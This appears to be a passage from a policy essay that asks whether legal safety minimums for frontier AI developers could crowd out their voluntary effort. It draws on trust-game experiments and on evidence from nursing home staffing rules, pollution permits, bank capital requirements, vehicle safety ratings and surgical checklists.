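The minimum of 5 cut the average transfer by about half, from 25.1 points to 12.2, and the minimum of 10 cut it from 23.0 to 17.5. If agents were purely selfish, or cared only about money and a fair or efficient split of it, a minimum could only have helped the principal. The minimum of 20 made no significant difference to the average transfer, and about as many agents gave more under it as gave less.

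Most of the drop in giving came from generous agents. When the minimum was 5, 64% of agents gave less if the principal imposed it, and their average fell from 32.1 to 10.3. Another 20% gave more, and the rest didn't change. The median transfer fell from 20 to 5, so at least half of the agents gave only the minimum. This is about as close as laboratory experiments have come to producing a de facto maximum. When the minimum was 10, 57% gave less, but they still gave 18.7 on average.

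Most principals seem to have anticipated this, since only 26% imposed the minimum of 5 and 29% the minimum of 10. When Kosfeld and Falk asked agents how they felt about the restriction, most of those who had reacted negatively said it signaled distrust and limited their autonomy.

In another version of the game, the experimenters took away the principal's choice and required every agent to transfer at least 10. The negative effect disappeared. Agents apparently objected much more to another person's decision to restrict them than to the restriction itself. A safety law falls somewhere between these two cases, because legislators chose to impose it, but an engineer who joins a frontier developer in 2027 will find it already in place.

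### Repetitions with other students

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students in all. They largely confirmed that some agents give less when a principal restricts them. But the loss was usually too small to significantly outweigh what principals gained by forcing selfish agents to give something.

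An earlier version of the work, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, covers three of the repetitions, two in Jena in Germany and one in Trento in Italy, and sets them beside the original results from Zurich:

| Students | Minimum | Average without it | Average with it | Agents who gave less with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich (original) | 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 64% |
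| Zurich (original) | 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 57% |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 5 | 16.7 | 13.8 | 40% |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 10 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 28% |
| Trento, mostly business and economics | 5 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 29% |
| Trento, mostly business and economics | 10 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 23% |
| Jena, mostly business and economics | 5 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 41% |
| Jena, mostly business and economics | 10 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 45% |

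The averages with a minimum are fairly similar everywhere, between 12 and 18 points, while those without one range from 9.5 to 25.1. The minimum did the most harm where people had been most generous, partly because someone who gives nothing has nothing to cut. This isn't reassuring for AI, because the objection concerns the developers that do the most voluntarily.

After the game, students in the repetitions also read about hypothetical workplaces in which a boss either trusted or controlled the staff, and rated how motivated they would be. Their answers closely resembled those of the Zurich students, with clearly lower motivation under control, even though control had affected their behavior in the game much less. Ploner and colleagues then paid 228 more students a flat fee to play the game, so that the points were worth nothing. This time, the minimum of 10 reduced the average transfer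 from 27.8 to 20.6.

People therefore seem to overstate how much a requirement would demotivate them, at least when their answer has no consequences for them. This is a reason to discount executives' warnings that regulation will reduce their staff's commitment. It also somewhat weakens the older case against detailed safety rules, which rested largely on testimony and interviews.

### When people don't mind a minimum

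*Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) suggests that people respond to a required minimum by giving less only when they consider it illegitimate. In its model, agents feel guilty if they give less than they think the principal expects. An illegitimate minimum lowers what the agent thinks the principal can expect, so the agent gives less without feeling guilty. This is close to the idea that a requirement changes what people consider enough.

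They first repeated the game with a minimum of 10 at the University of Mannheim. Forcing up low transfers gained principals 8.3 points on average, and the cutbacks by other agents cost them 6.9, so the net effect was indistinguishable from zero. About 37% of agents gave less under the minimum. Schnedler and Vadovic then changed the game in two ways:

- In one version, the principal had a 50% chance of facing a computer program that always gave as little as possible, and had to decide on the minimum without knowing which it was. The minimum was then a sensible precaution that didn't single out the human agent. Only 9% of agents gave less under it, and the loss from cutbacks fell to 2.1 points.
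- In the other version, the possible payoffs were the same as in the original game, but the instructions described them differently. The principal started with 20 points, and the minimum prevented the agent from taking them. Only 11% of agents gave less, and the loss from cutbacks was again significantly smaller than in the original game.

Frontier AI laws share features with both versions. They apply to every developer above a threshold, including ones that nobody has reason to trust, and they exist to protect the public from harm. Schnedler and Vadovic also note that more agents expected the minimum in these versions, so agents learned less from it about what the principal thought of them. The same is probably true of a law that companies have discussed with legislators for two years.

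Kessler and Leider (2013), in *Finding the Cost of Control*, tested more conditions. Their 464 participants at the University of Pennsylvania played 20 rounds with changing partners and roles. The minimum transfer was only 4 points, but before each round the two players could agree to transfer 40, which would leave both with 80. The agreement wasn't binding, but it created a norm.

When players had no agreement, most agents gave 4 points or less even when free to choose, and the minimum did not reduce transfers. When players had an agreement, the effect of the minimum depended on how it was imposed. If the principal imposed it on the agent, the average transfer was 23.7 points, compared with 28.9 when the principal left the agent free to choose. If one player imposed it on both of them before they knew who would be the agent, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

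In another version, the minimum applied only if both players asked for it. Agents whose partner asked for it gave 22.2 on average, and agents whose partner didn't gave 19.8. Part of this difference reflects punishment rather than a benefit of consent, because agents who had asked for the minimum gave less to partners who refused it. When neither player asked, the average was 27.0.

A higher minimum also did less harm. With 94 more participants and a minimum of 10, agents who had made an agreement transferred an average of 28.2 points when the principal imposed the minimum and 29.5 when the principal didn't, not a significant difference. Fewer agents transferred the agreed 40 points with the minimum (46%) than without it (57%). A stricter minimum that preserves the average but loses some of the most generous contributions is good enough for risks that depend on the weakest developer, but it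 could still be a loss where everyone benefits from the leader's research.

Kessler and Leider conclude that a minimum leaves the principal worse off only if there is already a norm of high effort, one side imposes the minimum on the other, the minimum is weak, and the agent rarely imposes minimums when acting as principal.

The American frontier laws seem to meet two of these conditions. Leading developers already tended to publish safety frameworks, and the legal minimum is weak. It's less clear that one side imposes the minimum on the other. The laws don't bind the legislators who pass them, but they bind each developer along with its rivals, and some developers asked for rules of this kind. In Europe, several developers chose to sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, although refusing wouldn't have freed them from the AI Act. On the remaining condition, AI developers routinely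 impose usage rules on their own customers, but that is weak evidence of how they react to being regulated.

### From students to a frontier developer

These results carry over to AI developers only if someone at the company sees the law as a sign of distrust or low expectations, wants to do less as a result, and controls enough of the company's safety work for that to matter. Safety staff, executives and investors each meet some of these conditions, but no group clearly meets all three.

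Safety researchers have motives most like those of the generous students, since many of them chose the job because they worry about the technology. But the law restricts their employer and protects those who warn of dangers. A researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast has little reason to resent a law that makes it publish its risk assessments. Researchers seem more likely to resent how the company implements the law, for example if a manager imposes a quota of tests and requires sign-off from the legal department. That manager is in much the same position as the principal who restricts an agent in the original game.

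Researchers also control only a part of the total. They decide whether to spend a weekend on an odd test result, while executives decide on hiring, computing power and release dates. Suppose the discretionary effort of staff makes up a fifth of a developer's safety work. If the law halved it, which is roughly what the minimum of 5 did to transfers in Zurich, the total would fall by 10%. Executives could make up for that with a modest increase elsewhere. (This arithmetic is too optimistic if the odd test result is the one that would have revealed a dangerous capability.)

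Executives control the budget, and some may well resent regulation, but cutting safety work would be a strange way to express that resentment. In the game, an agent who gives less punishes the person who imposed the minimum, whereas an executive who cancels safety tests mostly endangers the public and the company's reputation, and the legislature may never find out.

Most investors weren't offering safety as a gift, so a mandate is unlikely to make them feel distrusted in a way that affects safety. They could still come to see the legal minimum as enough. Before the law, a safety lead who wanted three more months of testing had to persuade the board that it was the responsible thing to do. Now a board member can answer that the company already complies. None of these experiments tests this mechanism, because the agents never have to justify their generosity to colleagues who would rather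 keep the money. This mechanism seems to be the most plausible psychological route to a de facto maximum at a frontier developer. The law could also have the opposite effect, because the safety lead can now defend some of the budget as legally required.

Some evidence on companies themselves comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), in which Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law, and Short and Toffel examined which of these followed through with better practices and results. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

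The facilities under the closest surveillance were the ones that kept their promises, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that oversight weakens motivation. The result on threats fits that idea better. But companies that commit only when a regulator threatens them were probably less willing from the start, and it's difficult to separate that from an effect of the threat. The study also measures whether companies kept their promises and complied with the law, which isn't the same as doing more than the law requires.

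The leading AI developers adopted their frameworks before they faced the threat of a statute, so by Short and Toffel's results they are among the companies more likely to follow through. A developer that writes its first framework in 2027 because New York requires it is less likely to do so. Surveillance is a weakness for all of them, since the American laws still rely mostly on developers' own reports. If frontier developers behave like the industrial facilities Short and Toffel studied, light oversight is a bigger threat to their voluntary commitments than resentment of being regulated.

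## What companies above the minimum did in other industries

When governments imposed safety and quality minimums on other industries, some companies were usually already doing more than the new rule required and could have cut back to the minimum. Some nursing homes did cut back, though on average they stayed well above the minimum. Paper mills and banks mostly did more when regulators became stricter. Which of these industries is the better guide to frontier AI depends largely on why the companies were already exceeding the minimum.

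### Nursing homes with more nurses than the law required

American nursing homes provide the most direct evidence. Many states require a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day, counting registered nurses, practical nurses and less-trained aides. States changed these minimums at different times, and inspectors collect staffing figures from nearly every home about once a year, so researchers can see which homes were already above a new minimum and how their staffing changed afterward.

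New Mexico introduced a minimum of 2.5 total nursing hours in August 2000, and Vermont introduced one of 3.0 hours in December 2001. Neither state had regulated total nursing hours before. Economists followed 104 nursing homes from two and a half years before the change to four years after it. Before the change, 42 had been below the new minimum and 41 had been more than 10% above it. The economists compared each group with the other 21, which were at the minimum or slightly above it and had little reason to change.

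Relative to those 21 homes, the homes below the line added 0.31 hours per resident per day, and the homes well above it cut 0.30 hours, or 18 minutes. The well-staffed homes had started about 0.9 hours above the line, so they cut about a third of that margin. They also used fewer contracted nurses, who are presumably easier to let go than employees. Because the two groups were almost the same size, the cuts nearly cancelled the gains, and the average across all 104 homes rose by less than 0.01 hours.

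Random variation could produce this pattern without any rule, though at face value it is the best field evidence for the objection that minimums become maximums. A home's reported staffing goes up and down with resignations, admissions and the accuracy of its reports. Some of the homes that look well staffed in one period are having an unusually good one, so on average the group looks worse in the next. Homes that look badly staffed tend to look better for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, moves both extremes toward the middle, which is the pattern seen here.

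The economists ran two relevant checks. In one, they grouped homes by their first inspection alone, which means most of the random drift should have happened before the rule took effect. The results were still in the same direction. But when they allowed each state its own time trend, the cut at well-staffed homes was no longer statistically significant. Some of the cut is probably real, but 0.30 hours may well be too high an estimate.

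It's also unclear whether the cuts harmed residents. At the homes that cut nursing hours, the share of residents who developed contractures (joints that stiffen from lack of movement) fell by 7.7 percentage points, and the share in physical restraints fell by 5.0 points. The economists had expected the opposite. Perhaps these homes cut the hours that mattered least, or perhaps nursing hours are a poor measure of care.

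### A smaller retreat in the national data

Park (2007), in *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care*, covers 15,217 homes across the whole country from 1998 to 2001. The sample includes well-staffed homes in states that didn't change their rules, so regression to the mean should distort the results less. These are the lasting effects of a higher minimum on nursing time per resident per day:

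| | Homes below the new line | Homes above it |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit | +2.0 minutes | −2.9 minutes |
| Nonprofit | +12.4 minutes | −0.4 minutes |

Only the increase at nonprofit homes is clearly distinguishable from chance. The cut at for-profit homes above the minimum is about 1.5% of what well-staffed homes typically provided, and is significant only at the 10% level. Medicare, the federal health program for older people, had also switched to a less generous way of paying nursing homes in 1998, which gave homes another reason to spend less on nurses.

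Where a higher minimum had taken full effect, the data included nearly twice as many homes below the minimum as above it. The gains therefore outweighed the cuts, though probably only narrowly among for-profit homes. One reason is that many for-profit homes never complied. Among homes of roughly average size, about 62% of for-profit homes met their state's minimum, compared with 84% of nonprofit ones. Because so many homes did not comply, these results are weak evidence of how the others respond to a minimum.

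Park suggests three ways nursing homes above the minimum might respond. They might assume the minimum is enough for safe practice and cut staff to that level, which is the usual objection. They might instead add staff to stay ahead of rivals that are improving. Finally, when the law makes badly staffed homes hire more nurses, nurses' wages rise at all homes, so a well-staffed home might employ fewer of them even if its managers never think about the minimum.

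The wage effect could matter for AI because people who can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities are presumably scarce too. If a law makes every developer hire them, or pay outside evaluators, the most careful developer may get less testing for the same budget. But developers, unlike nursing homes, can share much of what safety researchers learn. Higher pay should also attract more people to the field over time.

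After staffing minimums rose, inspectors recorded 15% to 17% fewer violations at homes already above them, compared with 6% to 14% fewer at homes that had to add staff. Park notes that many states started other quality programs at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the minimums. Still, a company that reduces the effort a law measures isn't necessarily reducing its effort overall.

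### What happened to the average

California raised its nursing home staffing requirement to 3.2 hours under a 1999 law, when only about a quarter of its homes met the new level. Chen and Grabowski (2014) studied this increase and a similar one in Ohio, using homes in other states for comparison. Total nursing hours rose by 5% on average, but nurse aide hours fell in the quarter of homes with the highest staffing. County Health Rankings' *State-level minimum nurse staffing requirements for nursing homes* also notes such cuts in its review of the evidence.

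The homes in Chen and Grabowski's study also hired more aides relative to professional nurses and cut staff who don't provide direct care, since the rule didn't count them. Even so, inspectors found fewer severe violations, and some health conditions that need intensive nursing improved.

Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, also studied a minimum-staffing law and found that nursing homes increased staffing in proportion to how far they had been below the new minimum. Aide hours rose by 10% on average and by up to 30% at some homes, but patients did no better. He used homes above the minimum as the comparison group, so his study can't show what those homes did. If they cut staffing, the law would look more effective than it was. For example, if homes below the minimum added 0.3 hours and homes above it cut 0.1, he would measure a gain of 0.4 hours.

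California raised its minimum again in 2018, from 3.2 to 3.5 hours. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared the state with neighbors that hadn't changed their rules and found that average staffing rose by 0.184 hours, or 4.8%. These figures imply that homes already averaged about 3.8 hours, well above the new minimum. If most homes above the minimum had cut their staffing to match it, the average would have fallen.

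Rachel Werner and colleagues found a similar average effect when they studied nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states, half of which had no mandate between 2010 and 2023. Mandates raised staffing without causing closures, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. Neither study separates homes above the minimum from homes below it, so some homes above it may have cut staff. If they did, homes below it added more staff than those homes cut, because average staffing rose.

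The effect of a minimum seems to depend on how many companies start below it. In California, most nursing homes had to improve, and few were above the minimum and able to cut back. In New Mexico and Vermont, about as many homes were above the minimum as below it, and the average barely changed. American frontier AI laws are less like California's rule in this respect, because they mostly require what leading developers were already doing. Since few developers have to improve, even a modest cutback by the leaders could cancel the gain in the average, though it would take a much larger cutback to lower the standard of the weakest developer.

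A minimum can also be too low to affect anyone much. Missouri abolished its staffing ratios, and staffing did not decline, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, an American legal advocacy group. Homes there said that most of them had already met the ratios. In Montana, where the requirement worked out at 1.2 hours for a typical home, Park's figures show an average of about 3.1. Evidently a very low minimum doesn't pull everyone down to it. (This doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since nobody knows what Montana's homes would have done without the rule.)

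### Homes that avoided the minimum altogether

California also requires nursing homes with 100 or more beds to have a registered nurse on site around the clock. In *Avoiding Regulation*, Cheng and League (2026) find that homes there are 158 times as likely to have 99 beds as 100, while states without the rule show no such pattern. On average, the homes that shrank to avoid the rule would otherwise have had about 114 beds.

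Homes that stayed large enough for the rule to apply had more registered nurses, but almost entirely because badly staffed homes had avoided the size threshold. The rule itself changed staffing very little. Cheng and League had data on registered nurses' total hours but not the time of day they worked, so they might have missed homes that moved existing registered nurses to the night shift. Their model also assumes that homes already meeting the requirement don't respond to it, so it isn't designed to detect cuts in staffing at those homes.

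This bunching occurs at the threshold that decides which companies a law covers, and it has little to do with how much they do once covered. Frontier AI laws have similar thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. A developer that keeps a model just below the computing threshold avoids the minimum. That could weaken the law, but it wouldn't show that the minimum had become a maximum.

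### Paper mills and banks

American factories that discharge waste into rivers need permits that limit how much they release. Pulp and paper mills have tended to release only about half of the oxygen-depleting waste their permits allowed. Shimshack and Ward (2008) report that about 98% of plants complied with their limits in an average month.

Shimshack and Ward found in *Enforcement and over-compliance* (2008) that many plants already well below their discharge limits cut discharges further when regulators issued fines, even if the fines went to other plants. Plants that had been violating their permits often went well beyond what the law required. They describe the total additional reductions as substantial. On the usual economic view, tougher enforcement should hardly affect an industry where most plants already comply, because only the violators have a reason to respond, and they should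 improve just enough to comply.

This is nearly the opposite of Bardach and Kagan's warning that strict enforcement would alienate conscientious companies. It also fits Short and Toffel's finding that closely watched facilities were more likely to keep their voluntary commitments. The main weakness is that regulators don't issue fines at random, and may fine polluters more when local residents or politicians are already pressing the whole industry to clean up. Companies also measure and report their own discharges, so a fine at a nearby plant could make managers more careful about what they report as well as what they release.

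Banks behave similarly when the minimum rises. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. They set the minimum as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and most banks hold more. For many years, British regulators gave each bank its own minimum and changed it from time to time.

Bridges, Gregory, Nielsen and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Capital Requirements on Bank Lending*, studied how banks responded to these changes between 1990 and 2011. After an increase, banks gradually rebuilt the margin they had held before. Suppose a bank holds 13% capital and its minimum rises from 10% to 11%. The bank still complies, but it will tend to raise its capital toward 14% to restore its 3-point margin. Someone who looked shortly after the change would see a margin of only 2 points and might mistake this for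 a decision to keep a smaller one.

The comparison is between banks whose requirements changed and banks whose requirements stayed the same or changed at other times. Regulators presumably raised the minimum for banks that worried them, and some of those banks might have built up capital anyway. A bank can also raise its capital ratio by lending less. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, 2019) studied a 2011 European increase that applied only to the larger banks in each country. Those banks raised their ratios mainly by shrinking their risky assets, and added little new capital. A safety measure expressed as a ratio can therefore improve without anyone putting in more money.

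### Why companies keep a margin

A company that wants only to comply may still have to do much more than the law requires. Suppose a paper mill is allowed to discharge up to 100 units a month. Its manager can choose the average level, but monthly discharges are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 24 units. If the mill aims for 100, it breaks the law in about half of all months. To break it in only 2% of months, the mill has to aim for about 51. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match the paper industry's record of discharges at about half the limit and 98% compliance.

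The example also shows why plants that already discharge far below the limit respond to enforcement. If heavier fines lead the manager to accept violations in only 1% of months, the mill's discharge target falls from 51 to 44. If the law instead lowers the limit from 100 to 90, the target falls to 41.

The size of the margin depends on how much results vary and how serious the consequences of a violation are. If a bank falls below its minimum, its supervisor may restrict it and its lenders may lose confidence in it. Raising new capital during a crisis is also expensive, so a large margin is worth its cost. The bank would need a much smaller margin if the penalty were small or if it could correct a shortfall overnight.

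Companies also exceed minimums because of their equipment. A factory that must remove 75% of a pollutant may find only systems that remove 60% or 90%, so it buys the 90% system. The same system may also remove other pollutants, and if the factory chooses it to meet the strictest of several limits, it will do better than required on the rest. Shimshack and Ward show that random variation and controlling several pollutants with one system can each make overcompliance rational for a company that cares only about profit.

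Customers, neighbors and staff may also want more than the law requires. A nursing home can attract private patients with better staffing, a factory's owners may want to avoid protests, and a nonprofit may have higher standards.

These reasons imply different responses to a new minimum. The mill keeps a margin because of the legal limit, so it does more when the limit becomes stricter, and the law has no independent voluntary effort to crowd out. But a nursing home that employed extra nurses before its state had any rule must have had other reasons, which a new minimum can weaken, for instance if patients start to assume that every licensed home has enough nurses. The evidence from mills and banks is therefore reassuring about raising or enforcing an existing minimum, but much less informative about introducing one where companies had been acting voluntarily.

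### Carmakers and refrigerator makers

Vehicle safety is an example of regulators following leading companies. In its early years after 1966, the American vehicle safety agency tried to force manufacturers to adopt technology they didn't want, and met strong resistance in court and in Congress. According to Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), its more recent rules mostly require technology that manufacturers were already installing or planning to install.

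Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, is one of their cases. When the agency was preparing to require it, by its own figures, about 29% of 2006 models had it and manufacturers planned to fit it to 71% of 2011 models. The final rule covered all new cars by the 2012 model year. It therefore affected at most the 29% of cars that manufacturers had not planned to equip, plus any they would have dropped from their plans without the rule.

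Companies that had already designed the technology into their cars have little reason to pull back after such a rule, which forces competitors to pay for the technology too. Mashaw and Harfst suggest that lawsuits and market pressure might have spread it to nearly every car anyway. The agency also publishes crash-test ratings of up to five stars, which give manufacturers a reason to exceed the minimum. But Mashaw and Harfst wrote a history of an agency, with no comparison group, and they don't measure whether the leading companies slowed down on technology that no rule covered.

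The history suggests a different worry about the AI laws, which also began by codifying leading companies' practices. Such a minimum may do no harm to the leaders and still achieve very little. Mashaw and Harfst think people probably died because the agency deferred to industry's timetable, with airbags as the clearest case.

Refrigerators have both a mandatory efficiency minimum and a stricter, voluntary government label, Energy Star. To earn the label, a typical full-size refrigerator had to use at least 15% less electricity than the legal maximum, and from 2008 at least 20% less. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Sébastien Houde (2022) found that manufacturers designed many models to just meet the Energy Star standard and charged more for certified models.

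This makes sense if customers look for the label rather than the exact consumption. Suppose the law allows 500 kilowatt-hours a year and the label requires 400 or less. A manufacturer gains a lot by going from 410 to 400 but much less by going from 400 to 390, because the 400 model already qualifies for the label. Companies therefore go well beyond the legal minimum, then stop at the next level that is rewarded. The bunching alone doesn't show that companies retreated from higher efficiency, but it does suggest that a voluntary AI safety certificate set above the legal minimum could draw developers up to its level, though probably not beyond.

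### Hospitals that invested in data security before they had to

All these studies measure how much companies did, but equal spending can buy different amounts of safety. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) examined American healthcare organizations' investments in data security and their later security failures. Organizations that invested before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested only afterward. This advantage was smaller under regulatory pressure, and voluntary investments were associated with a larger improvement than mandated ones.

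Kwon and Johnson attribute this to learning. An organization that invests voluntarily has to work out where it is vulnerable, while one that follows a mandate may buy what the rule requires without understanding the problem. If they are right, a law could reduce safety at a leading company even if its safety budget stayed the same, because the company would spend the money on compliance instead of investigating its own risks.

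Selection is an equally plausible explanation. Hospitals that act early may have better managers and security staff, who would get more from any investment. A mandate mostly adds investments by less capable hospitals, so the average mandated investment looks worse even if the law harms nobody. To separate these explanations, a study would have to follow the same early investors before and after a mandate. The result is a good reason not to expect a latecomer's required safety program to work as well as a leader's voluntary one, but it is only weak evidence that a mandate makes the leader's program worse.

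### Which of these reasons apply to frontier AI

Leading AI developers had safety frameworks before any law required them, which means much of their effort can't be a margin kept for fear of penalties. In this respect they are more like the well-staffed nursing homes in New Mexico and Vermont than like paper mills or banks. The comparison is somewhat discouraging because those homes showed the strongest signs of retreating toward the minimum, though the average home kept about two-thirds of its margin above it.

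The American laws also give developers little reason to build a new margin above the minimum. A mill needs a margin because it can exceed its limit by accident in a bad month, but a developer won't accidentally fail to publish a framework. Reporting deadlines are an exception, since a developer with 72 hours to report an incident will probably aim to report it sooner. And the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is too small to justify much expensive precaution by a company with billions in revenue.

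Developers seem more likely to leave a margin above the minimum in Europe. They have to mitigate systemic risks there without knowing exactly how much mitigation regulators will accept, and a mistake could cost them 3% of worldwide turnover. A cautious developer would do somewhat more than it thinks necessary. But a developer that expects regulators to accept almost any reasonable explanation may do less.

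How quickly a company can reduce its effort also matters. A nursing home can cut next month's hours, whereas a factory that has built a treatment plant saves little by switching part of it off. Frontier safety work includes both kinds of spending. Secure data centers and software that monitors misuse are costly to build and often protect against several risks at once, so a new minimum should not reduce them much. Computing power for tests, staff time and weeks of delay before a release are more like nursing hours. Contracts with outside evaluators may be especially easy to cut, as contracted nurses apparently were. A developer could therefore do less testing while its security stayed the same or improved.

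Outside pressure on AI developers is stronger for some risks than for others. Developers have good reasons to exceed any minimum on data protection and reliability, because business customers ask about both and a public failure is embarrassing. Customers can rarely judge catastrophic risks, so how far developers exceed a minimum for those risks depends more on their own convictions, public scrutiny and fear of disaster.

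| Industry | What companies above the line did | Why they were above it | Does the same reason exist in frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Some cut back, by 0.05 to 0.30 hours on average; nonprofits nationally hardly changed | Private patients, owners' own standards | Partly: conviction does, but customers can't judge catastrophic risk |
| Water pollution | Many cut discharges further when regulators issued fines | Random variation around a numerical limit, equipment that controls several pollutants | Weakly for American rules; more for security and monitoring systems |
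| Banks | Gradually rebuilt their margin after the minimum rose | Costly breaches, slow and expensive new capital | Hardly in the US, where fines are small; more in the EU |
| Hospital data security | Not measured, but voluntary investment worked better than mandated investment | Fear of breaches, better management | Yes, especially for theft of model weights |
| Refrigerators | Clustered at a voluntary line above the minimum | A label that customers recognize and pay for | Only if customers come to value a safety certificate |
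| Vehicles | Apparently kept the technology they had already adopted | Lawsuits, sales, crash-test ratings, designs already paid for | Partly: safety systems already built are similar, but buyers have no equally familiar ratings |

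## Checklists: when effort follows what is inspected

A law can misdirect a company's safety work without reducing it. Checklist compliance means a company satisfies the items on a list while neglecting the risk those items are meant to address. For example, a hospital may record that a surgical team went through every safety question when the team skipped most of them.

There is good evidence that effort follows what is inspected. There is much less evidence that this leaves people worse off than they would be with no checklist, and the objection to AI safety minimums depends on this second claim.

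### Why effort moves toward what inspectors can see

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the mechanism in a 1991 article, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker or company has several tasks, and outsiders can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same time or money, rewarding the measured ones more strongly draws effort away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be better to reward the measurable tasks weakly or not at all.

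Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers. Some run standard tests for bioweapons knowledge, and the rest look for failures that nobody has thought of yet. An auditor can verify only the tests. Suppose also that the protection from each activity equals the square root of the number of people doing it, so each added person contributes less than the one before. With five people on each, total protection is about 4.5.

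A law then requires as much standard testing as eight people can do. If the developer moves three researchers across, only two still look for new failures, and protection falls to 4.2. If it hires three more people instead, protection rises to 5.1. The same rule does harm or good depending on whether the company expands its safety team or only rearranges it. (The example also assumes that neither activity helps the other. In practice, software built for a required test may be useful for exploratory ones.)

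### Specific measures, outcomes and processes

Regulators can require a specific measure, an outcome or a management process. Companies can comply emptily with any of them, but in different ways:

| What the rule requires | Example for AI | What an inspector can verify | How a company can comply and neglect the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific measure | Run a named test for dangerous capabilities before release | Whether the company ran the test | Run it carelessly, or skip tests that would suit the model better |
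| An outcome | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden biology questions | The score | Train the model on questions that resemble the test |
| A management process | Write a safety framework and follow it | Documents and records of decisions | Write a vague framework, or complete the documents after making the decision |

Outcome rules, which let companies choose their own methods and judge them by results, can't be applied directly to catastrophic risks because the regulator can't wait and count the catastrophes. A developer whose models carried a 5% risk of catastrophe every year would still have a 77% chance of a clean record after five years. Any usable outcome rule therefore relies on a substitute, such as a test score, which companies can improve without reducing the risk.

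The American frontier AI laws mostly require management processes, so the main danger is that developers will produce documents that barely influence what their staff do.

### A surgical checklist in volunteer hospitals and across a province

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first cut and counting sponges before the patient leaves the room. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in 2009. Deaths and complications fell sharply, and health authorities around the world adopted the checklist.

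Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist in July 2010. David Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one:

| | Eight-hospital trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
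| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped somewhat but didn't come close to halving deaths.

Ontario's hospitals reported that they used the checklist in nearly every operation. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that many teams probably hadn't really used it. A 2012 study of 142 operations on children at a Texas hospital makes this plausible. The hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut, but observers in the operating room found that no team completed all of that part and that teams carried out an average of 4 of its 13 items.

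Box-ticking is probably only part of the explanation. The eight trial hospitals had volunteered and received help introducing the checklist, and some had lacked basic precautions that were already routine in Ontario. The trial also had no control group, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. Three months may be too short for a team to change its habits.

Results from South Carolina suggest that commitment matters. Fourteen hospitals there completed a voluntary program to introduce the checklist, and their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. But hospitals that finish a voluntary program are probably better run than those that don't.

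Ontario's patients did no worse after the checklist requirement, which is the most important result for the question of whether minimums become maximums. If surgical teams had replaced careful habits with a perfunctory checklist, deaths or complications should have risen. It seems more likely that many teams added a perfunctory checklist to whatever they were already doing.

### Cars reinforced on the side that testers crashed

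The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organization funded by insurers, publishes crash-test ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a car's front corner on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many cars did badly at first, and manufacturers strengthened them.

In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had earned its top rating of "good" on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned that rating on the passenger side. Three would have been "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". A visual inspection wouldn't have been enough to find the problem, because some structures looked the same on both sides but performed differently.

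This is a particularly clear example of effort following inspection, since drivers and passengers face much the same danger and differed only in whether the test measured their injuries. It also shows that an outcome standard can produce checklist compliance just as a design rule can. Manufacturers could choose how to protect people, but some protected only the occupant whose injuries the institute measured.

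But the test did make drivers safer, and nothing suggests that passengers were less safe than before 2012. The institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. It began rating passenger protection in 2017, which gave manufacturers a reason to improve the passenger side too.

An AI regulator could choose some tests at random, or keep them secret until a developer has finished training its model. A carmaker that doesn't know which side of the car the tester will crash has to reinforce both. Secret tests are harder to arrange for AI, because someone has to write new ones as capabilities change and stop them from leaking into training data.

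### Railroads and the amount of regulation

Critics of detailed rules can also point to American railroads. In *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, Ellig and McLaughlin studied large freight railroads between 1975 and 2013. Accidents fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013 while miles traveled doubled, so accidents per mile fell by more than 90%. The number of federal rail safety restrictions quadrupled after 1975.

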